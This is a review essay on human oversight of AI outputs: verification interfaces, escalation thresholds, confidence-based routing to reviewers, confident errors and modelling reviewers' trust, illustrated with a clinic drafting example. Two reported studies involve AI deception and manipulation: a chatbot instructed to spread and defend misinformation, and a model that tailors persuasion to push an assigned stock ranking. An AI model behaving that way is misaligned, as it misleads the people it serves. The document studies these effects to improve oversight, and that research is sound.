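Eighteen people used the system on collections of 60 documents, once with a plain list and once with each of two spatial layouts. They averaged 6.33 correct answers out of 10 with the list and 8.61 with either layout. The layout that arranged documents by their relation to the summary also cut the average time from 12.25 minutes to 8.24.

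The layouts mostly helped people find topics and relevant documents. They made little difference to finding contradicted or unsupported claims, which is unsurprising because every condition had the same labels and highlighted evidence. The experiment therefore supports the layouts as a search aid, but it did not test whether people would notice a wrong label.

The canvas can also show readers what a summary leaves out, which links from the summary cannot do. In another example, 26 of 60 documents formed a science cluster far from any summary sentence, so the reader could see that the summary barely covered them.

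*Attribution Gradients* (2025) addresses a similar problem in answers that cite scientific papers. Readers can open each citation to see excerpts that support or contradict the claim, then follow those excerpts to the papers they cite. Fifteen readers used the display, built with GPT-5.1, to revise claims. Graders rated their revisions higher than those made with a simpler tool on five of six quality measures. However, only seven readers filtered for contradicting excerpts, and the study did not measure error detection. The system also needed some human help and was too slow for live use.

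### Interactive displays of reasoning

If the output is the solution to a maths problem, the question already contains the facts needed to check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better layout helps people find the faulty step. They used school-level word problems with solutions of four to seven steps. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long.

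The 125 participants, all undergraduates, were randomly assigned to one of four formats. The first was plain text. The interactive text format showed one highlighted step at a time, and the interactive program set out the steps as simple code. The interactive graph showed quantities as nodes and the calculations between them as lines. In the bathroom problem, a reader could follow the width from 10 tiles to 60 inches to 5 feet. All three interactive formats also placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the problem's facts and gave each quantity its own colour.

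| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how many solutions people judged correctly, so the graph may be no better than the other two. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper also gives identical overall test statistics for accuracy, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying mistakes. Because the interactive formats share several features that plain text lacks, the experiment cannot show which feature helped.

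A bigger problem is that each student saw nine wrong solutions and only one correct one, from a dataset of 450 wrong and 50 correct. Zhou and colleagues call the 85.6% an error detection rate, but it is the share of all ten solutions that students judged correctly. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group.

The paper shows accuracy on correct solutions only as bars in an appendix chart and reports no false alarm rate. With one correct solution per student, each format had only about 30 chances for a false alarm, too few for a precise estimate.

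The averages imply that the graph group caught at least 84% of errors and the plain-text group at most 82%, however students judged the one correct solution. The graph group's higher rate could partly reflect a greater readiness to reject solutions, but the results for identifying the faulty step suggest that this was not the only reason. A student who rejected everything without reading would rarely pick the right step out of four to seven.

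The errors were also artificial. The solutions came from an existing dataset with nine types of inserted error:

- a wrong calculation
- a miscount
- a wrong value from the problem
- a contradictory step
- a missing step
- an invented fact
- a wrong unit conversion
- a wrong operator
- a wrong formula

No single type showed a significant difference between formats. Each wrong solution had a labelled faulty step for students to find. A real model may instead misread the question at the start and reason consistently from there, and a graph of that reasoning would look orderly.

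Undergraduates could also solve these problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues reply that checking a solution differs from producing one, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. That is reasonable, but the students had all the facts on the screen and knew how to do each step. A doctor checking a draft reply often has to find the facts first, and none of these displays would retrieve, for example, a medication list.

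Similar features can also make wrong answers more convincing. *HoT* (2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in a question to the steps of an answer. With the highlights, people decided about 15 seconds faster, but they judged 84.5% of right answers correctly and only 54.8% of wrong ones. According to the paper, highlights tend to make people believe an answer is accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, nine in ten solutions were wrong, so the students had little reason to feel reassured. Repeating it with mostly correct solutions would show whether the interactive formats still help people catch errors when errors are as infrequent as they usually are for reviewers.

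## Sending doubtful outputs to people, and what to show them

A good display makes each check quicker, but the clinic still has to decide which drafts doctors should check. Without any review, every wrong draft would reach a patient. But if doctors had to review every draft in full, they would spend most of that time on drafts that were fine, and many would start to skim.

Reviewers also make some correct outputs wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people, so letting people decide every case would have lowered accuracy.

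An escalation rule is a compromise between these extremes. It sends outputs to a person when a warning signal passes a threshold and releases the rest without review.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the clinic's software estimates the chance that each draft is wrong. A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs:

chance of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × harm of an error > cost of a review

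Suppose a review costs $5 of a doctor's time and the doctor catches half the errors. If a wrong appointment time does $50 of harm, a draft about appointments is worth reviewing only when the chance of an error is above 20%. If wrong advice about a drug does $10,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Few systems can estimate such small chances reliably, so the clinic might as well review every draft that mentions a drug.

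The quality of the signal matters as much as the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applied a cost rule of this kind to content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a platform's policy. In one test, the signal was the probability that GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, assigned to its own answer. The rule sent 38% of decisions to people, but too many of those decisions were already correct, so it cost $138, compared with $127 for no review at all.

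A second model, trained to predict errors from several signals, cut the reviews from 339 to 148 and the reported cost to $38. The paper overstates this saving because its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. If the benefit is counted once, the figures imply a cost of roughly $120, barely less than the cost of never reviewing. The same correction would push the $138 even higher.

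False alarms cost money and take up reviewers' attention. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) warns that too many of them overload reviewers, and proposes that a stronger model examine flagged cases before a person does. This would shorten the review queue, but nobody would see the errors that the stronger model missed.

### Escalation in the oversight-by-design pipeline

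In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (intelligent user interfaces), Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) build escalation into the whole process of generating a text, instead of adding a review at the end. Their example is a system that writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation and adapts them for people with cognitive disabilities or low vision.

The table follows an invented case through the pipeline's six stages. A patient should take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, but the draft tells her to take it once a day, which could kill her.

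| Stage | What happens | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles and requirements | Designers record users' needs, the rules for adapting text and the accessibility standards that apply | The patient's profile calls for short sentences and pictograms |
| Constrained generation | A language model fills in a fixed structure of headings and sections, following those rules | The draft reads "Take your tablets once a day" |
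| Automatic checks | Software scores readability, closeness in meaning to the source, and factual consistency with it | The draft is very readable, but its timing conflicts with the prescription |
| Escalation | The system holds back any draft that breaks a threshold until someone has reviewed it | The system holds the draft and marks the sentence about timing |
| Structured review | A reviewer approves it, rejects it or requests changes, and records why | A pharmacist changes "day" to "week" and notes the reason |
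| Updates | Staff revise rules, prompts and thresholds in response to recurring problems | After several similar errors, staff require weekly doses to name a weekday |

The pipeline needs several checks because each misses some errors. The Spanish readability formulas depend on word and sentence length, so "once a day" and "once a week" score about the same. The measure of meaning compares the whole text with its source, so one wrong word may hardly change the score. The factual check is more likely to detect the error, and comparing the draft with the timing in the structured medication record is probably the most dependable test. Jerry and colleagues therefore treat the scores as warnings and do not approve a text on scores alone.

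Their examples of triggers include text that is too hard for a patient's profile, a contradiction in dose, timing or route, and a missing safety warning. The system records which signal caused the escalation, which passage it concerns and what kind of reviewer must resolve it, such as a clinician for a wrong dose or an accessibility specialist for an unreadable layout. Patients rate how easy the text is to understand, from 1 to 5. Supervisors watch for trends such as a rising escalation rate or reviewers repeatedly overriding the same rule.

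This comes much closer to a testable design than a general promise of human review does, but the paper reports no user study and gives no values for the thresholds. Nobody yet knows whether reviewers in this pipeline catch more errors than reviewers who read every draft. One of the triggers may also be too broad. The policy sends any text with a "safety-critical" passage to a person, and almost every medication instruction has one. Read literally, the policy would send nearly all of these instructions to a reviewer, which the design is meant to avoid.

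The updates can also miss errors, because reviewers' corrections come only from drafts that the checks flagged. If a kind of error passes every check, no reviewer corrects it, and staff have no reason to change the threshold that let it through.

Some evidence from practice supports stopping a system when its output conflicts with a trusted record. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, which Amazon Pharmacy used to turn doctors' prescriptions into standard directions for patients. MEDIC offers no suggestion if, for example, its direction conflicts with a drug database or lacks a frequency. A technician then writes the direction unaided.

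In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, MEDIC gave suggestions for roughly 80% of cases. On those cases, another model trained on far more data had an error rate 42% lower than MEDIC's. Over all 1,200, however, the other model made 51% more errors than MEDIC, because it also wrote directions for the difficult cases where MEDIC gave none, and reported misleadingly high confidence in them.

When the pharmacy started using MEDIC, near-misses fell by 33%. A near-miss is an error that a pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient, so the count would also fall if pharmacists became less watchful. MEDIC also flagged mistakes in what technicians typed, and the trial does not separate the benefit of those flags from the benefit of MEDIC stopping when an output was doubtful.

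### Letting people judge only the doubtful sentences

The DeepMind study tested an escalation rule with people as well as software. Jain and colleagues took sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then named Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers assessed each sentence to provide the reference labels. The AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

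The AI judged each sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of those attempts passed a format check, and their majority verdict became the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of those 33 or so attempts that agreed with the majority, and sentences with confidence below 0.62 went to people. For example, if 30 out of 33 attempts gave the same verdict, confidence was 0.91 and the verdict stood. If only 20 did, confidence was 0.61 and the sentence went to people.

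This rule sent 280 sentences, or 15% of the total, to online workers for review. The researchers had screened these workers for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Right on those 280 | Right on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% (about 169) | 87.7% |
| People without assistance, by majority vote | 71.3% (about 200) | 89.3% |
| People shown evidence, by majority vote | 84.5% (about 237) | 91.3% |

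Without help, people got about 30 more of the doubtful sentences right than the AI did. This raised overall accuracy on the 1,918 sentences by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. When shown evidence, they got about 67 more right than the AI, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points to the reported 91.3%, allowing for rounding.

These are net figures, because people corrected some of the AI's mistakes but also replaced some of its correct verdicts with wrong ones. Routing helps only if the corrections outnumber the new errors, so reviewers need to be more accurate than the AI on the outputs they are sent, but not overall. The people here were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the doubtful sentences, because their accuracy fell less than the AI's as the sentences got harder.

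The gains may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 as one of the best thresholds for these same sentences and did not test it on new ones. The exact value was not critical, though, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

The 84.5% figure also depended on several people judging each sentence. Individuals who saw evidence were right 75.1% of the time, so an organisation with one reviewer per sentence could expect about 89.8% overall.

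### Ten ways to present the same sentence

The 84.5% came from people who saw what the AI had found but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues chose this display after an experiment with ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no assistance. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not.

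The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for four of the ten groups.

| Display | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

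The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The 71.3% in the first row and the majority-vote figure in the previous table are different measurements that match by coincidence.

Quotations helped people when the AI was right (p = .009) and did them no significant harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong people did much worse than with no assistance (p < .001), and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

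A likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In one of the paper's examples, the AI checks a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. It quotes one page that gives the daily requirement as 40 mg and another that gives the content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g. If the AI had misread these figures and called the sentence inaccurate, someone with only the quotations could still compare the numbers. Someone who also saw the AI's reasoning would have to notice the mistake in a fluent explanation of why the sentence was wrong.

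Selecting the quotations also seems to matter. People who saw only the raw search results took the longest and were no more accurate than people without assistance. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and some people may have ignored it.

The evidence that reasoning and verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of .023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Results with quotations also did not differ significantly from those with most other displays. Still, the pattern fits earlier results, such as Irons and colleagues' finding that participants caught far more errors with source passages than with an explanation.

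Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further test, raters earned a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on the cases the AI got wrong than those who worked unaided for the same bonus.

As in the Theta experiment, the best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time instead of 60.5%, and people had reacted the same way, those who saw its reasoning and verdict would have scored about 84%, and those who saw only quotations about 79%. A company that tested displays on ordinary outputs might therefore choose the one that does the most damage when people review escalated outputs.

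More recent experiments found that people also struggled to reject wrong AI answers when they were shown alternatives. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. One group saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, majority votes were right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with the candidates. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups, so other differences between them may have contributed. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people rarely picked the right one.

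### When reviewers have had practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of workers, many of whom had done fact-checking tasks in the meantime. Unassisted individuals judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

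Sending doubtful outputs to people still worked. Overall accuracy was 90.3% with majority votes from unassisted people, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the fullest display.

These results cast doubt on how much of the earlier 91.3% was due to the quotations. The 71.3% without assistance came from the first round of the study, whereas the people who reached 84.5% on the doubtful sentences could include returning raters. Practice probably explains some of the improvement from 71.3% to 84.5%. The later round's majority results can't be used to measure how much, because it had fewer votes per sentence and so they are not directly comparable.

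A display that helps new staff may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later. The simplest safeguard is to keep comparing how staff perform with and without it.

### Errors the model is confident about

The AI in the DeepMind study made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so had confidence above 0.62, so no reviewer saw them. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Roughly three quarters of the errors that remained after reviewers used the quotations were these unseen ones.

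Repeated sampling finds errors that a model makes inconsistently, but it can miss errors that the model makes every time. If the clinic's model does not receive the patient's medication list, it may recommend ibuprofen in all 50 attempts. Its confidence would be 1.0, and the draft would go straight to the patient, who takes warfarin.

Several studies suggest that such errors are common, at least in small open models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) posed financial questions to three of them and counted answers that were wrong but unanimous across eight further samples. These made up 5% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 19% from Qwen3-8B. Qwen was the most accurate of the three, yet about six in ten of its errors were unanimous. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. When models gave an answer with very high probability,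 agreement between samples was hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Better models may not remove the problem. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, but errors that a model repeats every time stay about as frequent or increase. This makes the remaining errors harder to find by resampling.

Step-by-step reasoning also seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. On one set of maths problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered both models and five sets of problems. Reasoning could still be worth using because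 it also made the models wrong less often, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by checking whether answers agreed.

A model's reported confidence is an imperfect way to decide which outputs people should review. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They usually reported less confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but their confidence in hallucinated answers was often still high. A confidence threshold low enough to spare most correct answers from human review would also let many hallucinated ones through.

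This may be why routing has worked less well outside fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and on the deception tasks the model's confidence identified its errors no better than chance.

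Shi and colleagues found more room for routing to improve accuracy, but were no more successful at achieving that improvement. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and other settings. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The DeepMind gains therefore depended on a confidence signal that happened to suit the task, and an organisation can't assume that its own system has one.

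Other signals can cover part of the gap. The clinic could send every draft about drug interactions to a doctor, however confident the model is, or compare each draft with the medication record. It could also use a trained error detector, as the framework by Tennakoon and colleagues does. A second AI model may catch some errors that the first repeats, but in the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes correlated more with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41).

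The clinic should also have someone check a random sample of the unflagged drafts. In the DeepMind data, about 7.6% of the confident verdicts were wrong. A random 5% of those verdicts would be 82 sentences, about six of them with errors. Correcting six errors would improve the outputs only slightly, but finding them would show that the unreviewed outputs were less safe than their confidence suggested.

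## Modelling the reviewer

In the DeepMind study, quotations helped new raters but made no significant difference once many of them had practised. Some designs therefore adjust the display to each reviewer. The system keeps a running estimate of the reviewer's expertise, trust or habits, called a user model, and uses it to choose what to show.

| What the model estimates | What it can draw on | What the clinic's tool might change |
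|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Job title, self-report, accuracy on past drafts | How much medical detail an explanation contains |
| Current trust | A rating after each draft, the tool's recent record | Whether to add reasons for or against the draft |
| Tendency to overrely | Wrong drafts accepted, copying, time spent | Whether the doctor must answer before seeing the draft |

A reviewer's expertise usually changes over months, but their trust can change after a single bad draft. The framework by Tennakoon and colleagues has a rule for updating expertise.

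Trust is also different from reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from older research on automation. A doctor who distrusts the tool may still send its drafts because forty patients are waiting. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists signals that researchers have used to estimate reliance, including how fast people accept a suggestion and how long they look at it. These signals are ambiguous, since a doctor who accepts a draft in four seconds may be careless or knowledgeable.

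### Adapting to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether an AI assistant should change its behaviour when a person trusts it very little or very much. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. Afterwards they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The system used this rating to decide what to show with the next problem.

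Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors used each version of the assistant. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time. For the science questions, the researchers also tested an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time.

Trust strongly affected whether doctors followed the AI's advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

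When the rating was 4 or below, the adaptive assistant added a supporting explanation, a few sentences written by GPT-4o on why the AI's answer was right. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Other groups either always got an explanation or never did. A further experiment tested delays instead of explanations.

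| What the assistant added | When | Compared with never adapting | When everyone always got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Low trust | Underreliance fell by 13–31%; accuracy rose by 10–19% | Doctors became less accurate |
| Counter-explanation | High trust | Overreliance fell by 10–23%; accuracy rose by 8–20% | Smaller benefits, and some harm with the overconfident AI |
| Ten-second pause before deciding | High trust | Less inappropriate reliance, higher accuracy | Not tested |
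| "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds | Low trust | No clear benefit | Not tested |

These figures cover only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The first three columns concern moments of low or high trust. An assistant that used both kinds of explanation, each at the matching level of trust, did better overall than one that used either alone.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 60 people. With adaptation, underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy at these moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

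The evidence that an adaptive assistant beats one that never intervenes is fairly good, but the evidence that it beats one that always intervenes is weaker, because the significance tests cover only the first comparison. The adaptive assistant also showed explanations less often than the one that always intervened, and people may read occasional explanations more carefully than constant ones. A group that got equally many explanations at random moments would have shown whether timing mattered.

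The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which may explain some of their benefit. The interventions could also change people's trust, so the low-trust and high-trust moments may have come from different people in each group. When the researchers averaged results by person, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough of these moments to be included.

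### Estimating trust without asking

Few doctors would rate their trust after every draft, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate it from the record of the session. One of their methods works as follows:

new estimate = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose the clinic's tool starts the estimate at 0, sets *r* to 0.3 and adds a counter-explanation when the estimate exceeds 0.6. A doctor reviews three drafts and learns each time that the draft was right.

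| Draft reviewed | Calculation | Estimated trust | Next draft comes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment time | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.30 | Nothing extra |
| Knee exercises | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.30 | 0.51 | Nothing extra |
| Blood test result | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.51 | 0.66 | A counter-explanation |

The fourth draft tells the patient on warfarin that she can take ibuprofen. Because the estimate has passed 0.6, the tool adds a warning that ibuprofen may be unsafe with a blood thinner, and the doctor checks the medication list.

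If the third draft had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.06 and the ibuprofen draft would have come without a warning, though the patient would have been in just as much danger. A trust estimate indicates how the doctor may react to a draft but not whether the draft is wrong, so a tool needs to estimate that separately.

The formula also gives the same score to every doctor who sees the same three outcomes, even one who disliked the tool from the start. That may be why such methods worked poorly. The researchers tested five, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 out of 1. F1 combines the share of low-trust or high-trust moments a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a method that scores 0.5 might miss half of these moments and be wrong in half of its alarms.

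The methods also benefited from participants learning the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor in a clinic may never find out whether a reply was right.

### Signs of overreliance in clicks and copying

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for more detailed signals. They gave 77 people a chatbot, based on GPT-4, that had been instructed to supply plausible misinformation and defend it if challenged. Participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. One of the chatbot's false claims was that matches are crucial on the moon.

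A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then checked which groups came from people whose final work contained more of the misinformation.

| Task | Linked to more overreliance | Linked to less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Pasting whole paragraphs five or six times a minute | Pasting one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards |
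| Summary and trip planning | No matching pattern | Reading the task before using the chatbot |
| Survival ranking | Returning to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking alone |
| Summary | Scrolling quickly and copying long blocks | Editing specific words and sentences |
| Survival ranking | Pausing, then asking the chatbot a follow-up question | No matching pattern |

In the last row, the chatbot talked people out of their doubts when they questioned its error, for example by asking "But there is no air on the moon?" This is surprising because pausing to ask such a question seems like good reviewing. The chatbot had been instructed never to back down, so the same behaviour might be a good sign with a model that admits mistakes.

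Liu and colleagues suggest using the patterns as triggers. For example, after repeated pasting, the system could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text so that the user checks them. They have not tested this and say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

The patterns also varied by task, and none appeared in all three. The study gave each stretch of activity the person's score for the whole task, so it cannot show that someone was overrelying at that moment. Every participant received misinformation. Pasting a correct paragraph unchanged is efficient, but a trigger based on pasting would interrupt that too. Time pressure could produce the same behaviour, since each task had a 15-minute limit.

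### Overreliance as a stable habit

Reviewers would be easier to model if people who overrely on AI today also did so tomorrow. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested this over a single session in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted following either kind of flawed recommendation as overreliance.

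The analysis divided people into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. In both experiments, with 159 and 316 people, a person's group in the first part of the session predicted their group in the second (p < .0001). The test statistics imply that about seven in ten people stayed in the same group, compared with five in ten by chance, so the habit is real but far from fixed. It also depended on working conditions, since behaviour in a first block without time pressure did not predict later behaviour, when some blocks had a timer.

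Personality questionnaires were less useful, as none of the traits measured, including neuroticism and enjoyment of effortful thinking, significantly predicted overreliance. However, the paper reports correlations of about −0.3 with p-values of .07 and .10, and such correlations would be clearly significant in a sample of its stated size, so some of these numbers must be wrong. The questionnaires were also very short, so personality may matter more than the study suggests.

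Knowing how much someone relies on AI could help a system choose when to show its answer. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half got 55% right when they saw the AI's recommendation immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant half were about equally accurate either way, but faster when they saw the recommendation immediately. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test a system that chose between the two designs for each person.

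A system can also learn by trial and error which support helps each person, without using a profile. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool that does this. Srinivasan and Thomason object that the tool assumes a person's response to each kind of support stays the same over time, although earlier advice may have changed their trust. A follow-up by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, supports the objection because people seemed to learn different strategies depending on the assistance they had seen before.

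Learning by trial and error may still work. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos at Harvard in which adaptive support led to more accurate decisions than fixed support that gave people the answers. Giving people the answers is a weak baseline, though, and a better fixed design might have done as well.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

A system might reasonably give experts fewer warnings. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. GPT-4 gave advice that was right 80% of the time.

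| | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Followed wrong advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Rejected right advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |

The rows with AI are averages over the four displays that included advice. The tutors overrelied less but underrelied more, and because most of the advice was right, they were less accurate. Both groups have a d′ of about 0.4, so they were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the tutors were readier to reject it. If both groups kept behaving this way with a worse AI, the tutors would be more accurate once less than about 58% of its advice was right.

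Many of these errors would have happened without the AI. On the items where its advice was wrong, tutors working without it made mistakes 51.6% of the time and non-tutors 53.6%. The AI raised these error rates by about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for non-tutors.

The study is a poor test of expertise, however, because the tutors did no better than the other participants when working without AI. Their training may have given them confidence without giving them an advantage on this task. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience did reduce the effect of wrong suggestions, though even very experienced readers became much less accurate. A user model should therefore estimate expertise from how well a person separates right outputs from wrong ones on the task at hand, not from their job title.

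### When personalisation persuades

A system with information about its user can also argue more effectively. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that an investor could reasonably rank in any order and assigned the AI a ranking to defend, regardless of what the participant thought.

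For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality. Independently of that split, for half of all participants it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household. The evidence stayed the same throughout.

Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Yet people did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. They noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more, but this did not stop them from changing their rankings. Matching their style had no significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither kind of personalisation changed how likely people said they were to invest in the AI's preferred stock, so the effect may be limited to the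 rankings.

This looks more like persuasion than information. A person's income and household can matter to an investment, but an adviser trying to inform them would let those facts change its recommendation. Here the AI used them to support whichever ranking it had been assigned. A drafting tool could do the same by telling a busy doctor that a short reply about ibuprofen suits her workload, when she needs to know that the patient takes warfarin.

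Adaptation could therefore raise trust or agreement without raising accuracy. However, the assistant in *Adjust for Trust* did make people more accurate, partly by arguing against its own answers. Both results are plausible because the two systems had different aims. Developers can check which effect their own system has by measuring separately how often people accept right outputs and wrong ones. This was not possible in the stock study because no ranking was wrong. A trust survey would have missed the change in behaviour.

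### Objections to keeping a profile

Each reviewer supplies little data on how well they detect errors. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a doctor sees about five wrong ones in 100 reviews, and only those five help measure her detection rate. If she catches three, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The system can start from the average for all doctors and adjust it slowly for each one, or it can add test drafts with known errors. The alien puzzles suggest that even a small sample has some value. At the pace people worked, they saw only about three to six flawed recommendations in each half of the second experiment. But the AI's recommendations were flawed 40% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, a doctor would need roughly 60 to 120 reviews to see as many.

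Small samples also lead to misclassified users, and some of these errors do more harm than others. A careful doctor loses time if the system wrongly makes her answer before seeing the draft. If it wrongly classifies her as distrusting the tool and adds reasons to accept a bad draft, a patient may get the wrong advice. A cautious design would show everyone the medication list and use the profile only to add pauses or warnings. It would also compare users' trust with the tool's accuracy, since Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be justified when the AI is much better than the user.

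Privacy is harder to resolve because a log of every pause and paste could help a doctor review better, but a manager could also use it to rank staff. The clinic can keep the log on the doctor's own computer, delete it after each session and bar its use in performance reviews. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

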